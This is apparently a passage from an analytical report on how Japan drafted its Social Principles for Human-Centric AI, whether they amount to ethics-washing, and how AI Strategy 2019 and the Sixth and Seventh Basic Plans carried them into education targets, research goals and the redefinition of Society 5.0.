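| BSA: replace the duty to explain with an assessment of what explanation is suitable | Keep the duty, add mechanisms suited to each use | Duty kept, but explanations vary with the use as well as the situation |
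| BSA: secure the free movement of data across borders | Call for data to flow across borders | Data should be usable across borders, given privacy and security |
| BSA: open non-confidential government data | Promise to open more data | Nothing added |
| JEITA: leave room for humans to intervene | Add a clause on system design | Nothing added |

BSA had mixed success. Tomoyuki Higuchi, a statistician, argued that softening the sentence on rare events would weaken a warning against trusting AI beyond its abilities, and Kitano agreed. Nakagawa pointed out that Japanese privacy law restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection, so a promise of free data flow could contradict the law. Kitano thought the proposed sentence on government data had no limits and that the council could not commit to it.

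JEITA's request led to an argument over a clause, drafted by the secretariat, under which designers would let humans step in and make the judgment. The secretariat noted that the European draft contained a similar idea, such as a stop button. Nakagawa replied that Europeans still thought of AI as a tool that humans could fully control, whereas the Japanese approach was to work with it towards a good result. Hori gave the example of avoiding collisions between aircraft, where AI often did better than people. Kitano went further, arguing that if a system was reliably better than a human, requiring human intervention could lower its quality and lead to deaths. The representative of the Japan Medical Association also opposed the clause, and the council dropped it.

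Kitano's argument is good for a proven collision-avoidance system. It is much weaker for the hiring tool, where nobody has to act within seconds and people dispute what "better" means. A clause limited to decisions about individuals could have met the objection. Instead, "human-centric" in the Social Principles means that people choose how to use AI and should benefit from it, with no guarantee that a person can overrule it in a given case. The communications ministry's guidelines had at least kept a principle of controllability. Haruo Takeda of Hitachi, a member who presented the principles at a UNESCO forum in Morocco in December 2018, was uneasy with "human-centric" for a different reason. He called the principles "human-oriented" because putting humans at the centre had damaged the environment around them.

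The council added a footnote to the final Japanese text that does not appear in the official English version. It lists concerns on which the European experts had not agreed, including covert AI systems, the scoring of citizens without their consent, and lethal autonomous weapons. It describes them as matters for Japan to consider in future as necessary.

Keidanren is not among the named commenters. Its *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019), a plan for companies, appeared on 19 February, after the consultation had closed. It has five principles, including diversity and "trusted quality AI", and a five-level scale on which companies can judge how ready they are for AI. On liability, it emphasizes agreements between the parties, which would do little for a job applicant who has no contract with the software's developer. Kitano presented the strategy to the council on 28 February, but by then the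 draft already contained the idea of AI-readiness. Any influence Keidanren had on the principles came mainly through its people on the council.

### Is this ethics-washing?

"Ethics-washing" means adopting ethical principles to look responsible and put off regulation. Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* applies the term to Japan as a whole and makes three arguments. First, Japanese policy treats ethics as something to add after engineers have developed a technology, so that the public will accept it. Second, the government cared more about leading the international discussion than about the principles' content. Third, visions of a perfect future society draw attention away from present harms, especially discrimination against women.

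Wright relies on official documents and roughly hour-long interviews with three experts who had served on the drafting committees. The best example is the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which put a humanoid robot maid in the form of a young woman on the cover of its journal in 2014 and created an ethics committee in response to the protests. The committee's 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism. This supports Wright's first and third points, but it concerns a learned society, not the government.

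The strongest evidence on the Social Principles themselves concerns weapons. An interviewee told Wright that the council had considered banning military AI in the spirit of Article 9, the constitution's renunciation of war, but dropped the idea as too political and an obstacle to international agreement. The minutes partly confirm this, since Ataka proposed at the first session banning AI in weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. Only the mention of autonomous weapons in the Japanese footnote remains.

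Some of the other evidence is weaker. Wright cites the council member Arisa Ema for the figure that 13.8% of those who created the principles were women. Three women out of 25 would be 12% and four would be 16%, so Ema must have counted a different group. Wright also reads a passage about crossing the boundaries of nation, race and gender as promising a society without them, but the passage is about cooperation and diversity in research and staffing. Wright describes the Social Principles as essentially a merger of the communications ministry's two sets of guidelines, but the Principles drop controllability as a principle, add education, competition and innovation, and are meant mainly for different readers.

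The larger problem is that ethics-washing is partly a claim about effects, and three interviews with drafters cannot show what companies or ministries did afterwards. The charge is only half right about motives. Several members did want principles that would help Japanese industry, but they argued for this openly in public sessions. They also kept the duty to explain against the wishes of a software lobby. Wright's most convincing criticism is that the principles have no means of enforcement and give an injured person nothing she did not already have.

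The drafters had several reasons for keeping the principles broad and voluntary. Nakagawa thought a narrower definition of AI was possible, but recalled that the council preferred a wide one because nobody knew how the technology would develop. At the first session, Hori warned that the principles would need revising, because some earlier government reports were already going out of date. Kitano wanted to identify what had to be safe and fair for AI to spread quickly, and saw no value in regulation for its own sake. Non-binding wording also made it easier for countries with very different laws to agree.

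These are good reasons to keep a general text flexible, but they do not rule out narrow laws alongside it. In May 2018 Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher on the council, argued that modest legislation in advance could protect innovation. If an unregulated technology causes a shock, he said, a democracy may respond with severe rules that are then hard to relax, and there was a risk of this with drones under Japan's aviation law. The final text leaves room for such legislation by listing law among the methods of governance, but it proposes no law.

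Flexibility also depends on someone revising the text. One commenter asked when that would happen, and the secretariat replied that there would be no fixed schedule. The council at least continued to exist. The government revised its membership in December 2020, and the Cabinet Office's *令和 4年度 第 2回 人間中心の AI社会原則会議 議事要旨* (2022) records a meeting in December 2022, with Sudoh and Kitano still in charge.

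## Did the vision and the principles change what the government did?

The government turned Society 5.0 and the Social Principles into a long list of tasks with deadlines for its ministries, but very few of the tasks concerned ethics. Ministers adopted this list, AI Strategy 2019, less than three months after the principles. Its most measurable results are in education. By August 2025, universities and technical colleges had enough places on approved AI courses to meet the government's targets, but the official figures don't show how many students finish. The government redefined Society 5.0 in its Sixth Basic Plan in March 2021, and the Seventh, five years later, mentions it once.

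### Catching up with the United States and China

The ministers who had adopted the Social Principles set out their plans in the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019). It was the government's third AI plan in just over two years, following a technology strategy in March 2017 and an action plan in August 2018. The ministers wrote that it was hard to call Japan competitive enough in AI, and acknowledged that it had fallen behind while American and Chinese companies competed over the uses of big data. They also said that research was lagging, that Japanese scientists had been slow to use data and computing power, and that the leading public institutes rarely worked together.

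The ministers chose to compete instead in "real world industry", meaning fields such as medicine, farming, logistics and factory equipment, which create value through contact with people, nature and machines. Japanese companies were strong in these fields, and nobody had yet collected much of the data. The ministers left online shopping and social networks for later study. Even in Japan's strong fields, they saw a danger that if profits moved to service platforms, Japanese machines could become mere terminals for other companies' services. Kitano had raised a similar fear on the council that wrote the Social Principles.

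The Strategy has four objectives:

1. Build the world's best AI workforce relative to population, and attract talent from abroad.
2. Lead the world in applying AI to real-world industry.
3. Develop technologies for a "sustainable society that incorporates diversity", so that women, older people, foreigners and others can take a full part in it.
4. Lead international networks for AI research, education and social infrastructure.

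The third objective is the closest to the Social Principles, whose three values the ministers promised to respect. The ministers also expected companies to "comply with" the principles. This was stronger than the wording of the principles, under which companies were meant to write their own rules, but the ministers did not enforce this with inspections or penalties.

Most of the Strategy consists of tasks, each with a deadline and a responsible ministry. Its five priority areas are health and care, agriculture, disaster resilience, transport and logistics, and smart cities. Almost all commercial farmers were to use data in their work by 2025, and everyone who manages public infrastructure was to use new inspection technology by 2030. These areas overlap heavily with the 11 systems of the Fifth Basic Plan, so the vision of 2016 did carry over into a work programme. It is harder to tell how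 much of the work the vision caused, because ministries already run farm, road and hospital projects and could have proposed many of the same ones without it.

### The 6% productivity figure

For the second objective, the ministers suggested labour productivity as a measure of competitiveness. In 2017 an hour of work produced $47.5 in Japan, $72.0 in the United States, $69.8 in Germany and $67.8 in France. These figures use purchasing power parity, an exchange rate that adjusts for what money buys in each country. The ministers said Japan's nominal productivity would need to grow by over 6% a year to match the others in about ten years.

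Growth of 6% a year for ten years multiplies productivity by 1.06^10, or about 1.79, which takes Japan from $47.5 to about $85. If American productivity stayed at $72, Japan would need growth of only 4.2% a year to catch up. At 6%, Japan catches up if American productivity grows by no more than about 1.7% a year, because $72 × 1.017^10 is also about $85. The limits for Germany and France are roughly 2.0% and 2.3%. If American productivity grew by 3% a year, it would reach about $97, and Japan would need 7.4% a year to catch up.

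Nominal growth also includes inflation, so Japan could reach 6% partly through rising prices. That would not help it catch up if prices rose faster in Japan than in the United States, because the purchasing power adjustment would cancel the difference.

The ministers offered the 6% growth rate as a reference, not a formal target, and didn't estimate how much of that growth AI could supply. They used it to argue that Japan needed a "very bold change in industrial structure". Three years later, the matching passage of the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022) still called for drastic reform but gave no growth rate.

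### Did schools and universities meet the targets?

The education targets were much more precise. They were set for 2025, and the ministers compared the knowledge they wanted everyone to have with the traditional basics of reading, writing and the abacus. The education and science ministry (MEXT) listed most of the targets again on a slide from March 2026, next to its latest results.

| Group | Yearly target for 2025 | Result on the MEXT slide |
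|---|---|---|
| High school graduates | All, about 1 million, with basic literacy in data science and AI | None |
| University and technical college graduates | All, about 500,000, with introductory skills | Places for about 550,000 |
| The same graduates | About 250,000 able to apply AI in their own field | Places for about 250,000 |
| Experts | About 2,000, including 100 "top class" | None |
| Working adults | About 1 million retrained | None |

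Some of the targets came from fairly rough calculations. The ministers based the number of experts on the roughly 6,000 Japanese companies with capital of at least 1 billion yen, so 2,000 a year would supply one for each company every three years. They based the 100 top experts on a count of about 500 industries. They meant the applied-skills target to cover all 160,000 students a year in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, and 30% of the 370,000 in the humanities and social sciences. These add up to about 270,000, a little more than the target.

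High schools were to teach the basics through a subject called Information Study I, which the ministers wanted many more universities to use in their entrance exams. For universities and technical colleges, the main tool was certification. MEXT has certified courses that meet its requirements at a literacy level since 2021 and at an applied level since 2022. According to *2022年度 数理・データサイエンス・AI 教育プログラム認定校公表* (2022), a report by the educational publisher Obunsha, MEXT certified 78 literacy programmes in the first year and another 139 in the second, when it approved every application at both levels. The applicants may have been well prepared, or the standard may have been low.

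The scheme grew quickly. In August 2024, there were 494 literacy programmes with places for about 500,000 students a year, and 243 applied programmes with places for 190,000. By August 2025, there were 592 literacy programmes and 366 applied programmes. MEXT announced another 20 literacy programmes and 28 applied programmes in February 2026.

The government therefore met both university targets on its own measure, which counts the students in each year group who could take a course. The University of Fukui's *2024 年度「数理・データサイエンス・AI 教育プログラム」自己点検・評価結果* (2025), a self-assessment, shows how far that number can exceed the number who complete one. The university's literacy programme was open to 3,435 students, and 408 of them (12%) completed it in the 2024 fiscal year. The eligible students probably belong to several year groups, so the share who finish before they graduate should be higher. Most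 eligible students did not sign up that year, and those who did passed 408 of their 466 course registrations. At the applied level, the engineering faculty had 2,373 eligible students and no completions yet. These figures cover only one university, but they are a good reason not to treat 550,000 places as 550,000 trained graduates.

In *AI Strategy 2022*, the government reported that Japan was achieving its goals in education and company training, but that the benefits for skills, industry, research and diversity had not yet fully appeared.

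Even so, education is the clearest case of the government acting on one of the Social Principles. The Strategy set numerical targets and deadlines for the education principle and backed it with grants. It also included critical thinking, so that students and workers would not accept the results of one-sided data analysis or AI without question. The principle was also the easiest to adopt, since companies wanted skilled workers and nobody had to give up any power.

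### One page on ethics

The Strategy's chapter on ethics is one page long, compared with eight pages for its basic literacy plans. Under the chapter's first initiative, five government bodies were to establish the seven principles in society by the 2020 fiscal year. Under the second, seven bodies were to build an international framework by 2021, which would also address "ethics dumping", the practice of moving unethical research to countries with loose rules. The chapter does not explain how to tell whether the principles had taken hold. The justice ministry has no part in either initiative, which is consistent with the absence of remedies from the principles.

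The Strategy's final chapter assigns a panel of experts to monitor progress on both the Strategy and the principles.

More of the practical work on ethics is in an appendix on research. Under the heading "Trusted Quality AI", the ministers set four goals for the 2025 fiscal year and gave them to MEXT and the economy ministry:

- **Privacy:** technology that protects personal data while allowing it to circulate.
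- **Bias:** theories and techniques to remove broad biases from data, algorithms and the way people operate AI systems.
- **Explanation:** an account of how deep learning reaches its results, and tools that make those results easier to understand.
- **Quality assurance:** ways to define what an AI system is for and to test how well it works within those limits, especially in high-risk uses.

These goals are more concrete than anything in the ethics chapter, and they correspond to demands in the Social Principles. The ministers said the goals were meant both to reflect the principles and to gain a competitive advantage. The heading suggests that business had some influence, because Keidanren had used "trusted quality AI" as one of its principles in February 2019.

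Research of this kind can make it possible to follow a principle, but it does not require anyone to do so. A good tool for detecting bias would help the rejected job applicant only if the employer chose to use it. The Strategy also includes uses of AI that could seriously affect individuals. For instance, the National Police Agency was to start trials of AI in police work in the 2019 fiscal year. The entry for these trials mentions no safeguards, and the agency has no role in the two ethics initiatives.

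### How the Sixth Plan redefined Society 5.0

The Cabinet adopted the Sixth Basic Plan on 26 March 2021, after a year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Society 5.0 was supposed to use data to change how society worked, but in its overview of the plan, CSTI wrote that digitalisation had become an end in itself over the previous five years, and that organisations had mostly used it to do their existing work more efficiently. It also wrote that Japan's standing in research had continued to slip.

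CSTI believed the pandemic had made these problems more urgent. Japan had to change quickly to limit infection while keeping the economy running, broken supply chains had shown the need for resilience, and work and teaching had moved online. The government used stronger language in *AI Strategy 2022*, which describes "an unbelievable delay in our country's digitization". Many of the problems had little to do with AI. Offices still sent information on paper, and it was often unclear who owned the data.

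The new definition, quoted on the Cabinet Office's website, describes Society 5.0 as a society that is sustainable and resilient against threats and uncertainty, keeps people safe and secure, and lets each person achieve their own form of well-being. In the earlier definition, Society 5.0 was to bring economic growth and solve social problems. CSTI's overview explains well-being in terms of education that develops everyone's abilities, varied ways of working, and a chance to take part in society throughout a hundred-year life.

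The government's plans for using data also became more ambitious. In 2016, it planned to use sensor data to improve particular services. Now it wanted a "digital twin", or working digital copy, of every element of society, which planners could redesign before changing the real thing. A city could, for example, test new bus routes on its copy. The Cabinet Office also defined "human-centred" more clearly than in 2016, saying that citizens would play a central role in decisions about these changes. That role remains an aspiration, because the Cabinet Office's page does not describe a procedure for it.

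The Sixth Plan gave the humanities and social sciences a larger role than the Fifth had. In 2021 an amended Basic Law explicitly brought them within the scope of the plans, and the Sixth introduced *sogo-chi*, or "convergence knowledge", which combines them with the natural sciences. The Cabinet Office considers this necessary to deal with the ethical, legal and social effects of new technology. MEXT (2026) also connects it with large national research programmes on social problems. The Seventh Basic Plan keeps the idea but has no indicator that measures it.

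The Fifth Plan nearly met its government spending target, with 25.9 trillion yen against about 26 trillion, according to government slides from April 2026. Public and private spending together reached 3.5% of GDP, below the 4% target. The Sixth Plan's five-year targets were 30 trillion yen in government spending and 120 trillion in total. Government budgets came to 43.6 trillion, although this includes money in funds for work after the plan's end. Total spending was 86.3 trillion in the first four years. At that rate, it would reach about 108 trillion over five years, about 12 trillion short of the target.

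The extra money has not yet reversed the decline in research. Japan ranked 13th for highly cited papers in 2021–2023, down from fourth in the early 2000s. Those years cover only the start of the Sixth Plan, and research takes time to publish, so it is too early to judge the plan by this ranking. The share of their time that academics spent on research fell slightly, from 32.9% in 2017 to 32.2% in 2022.

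### What survived

The government has kept the voluntary approach to AI of 2016 to 2021, but it uses less of that period's vocabulary. In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries finished merging the earlier guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary. Parliament passed a law on AI in May 2025, but it mainly promotes research and use, and it sets no penalties for companies that develop or use AI badly. The Seventh Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 27 March 2026, mentions Society 5.0 once, as something to keep in mind, and then gives a new definition of the future society based on a strong economy, national security and well-being. The summary of the plan by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI) leaves the name out. The new priorities are reviving Japanese science and linking it to security, and this is the first Basic Plan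 to promote research with both military and civilian uses, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026). CSTI's *諮問第54号「統合イノベーション戦略2026について」に対する答申（案）* (2026), a draft of the yearly strategy, also opens with the revival of science. MEXT kept a chapter on realising Society 5.0 in its white paper of July 2026, and the phrase "human-centred society" still appears in the Seventh Plan, in a passage on smart cities.
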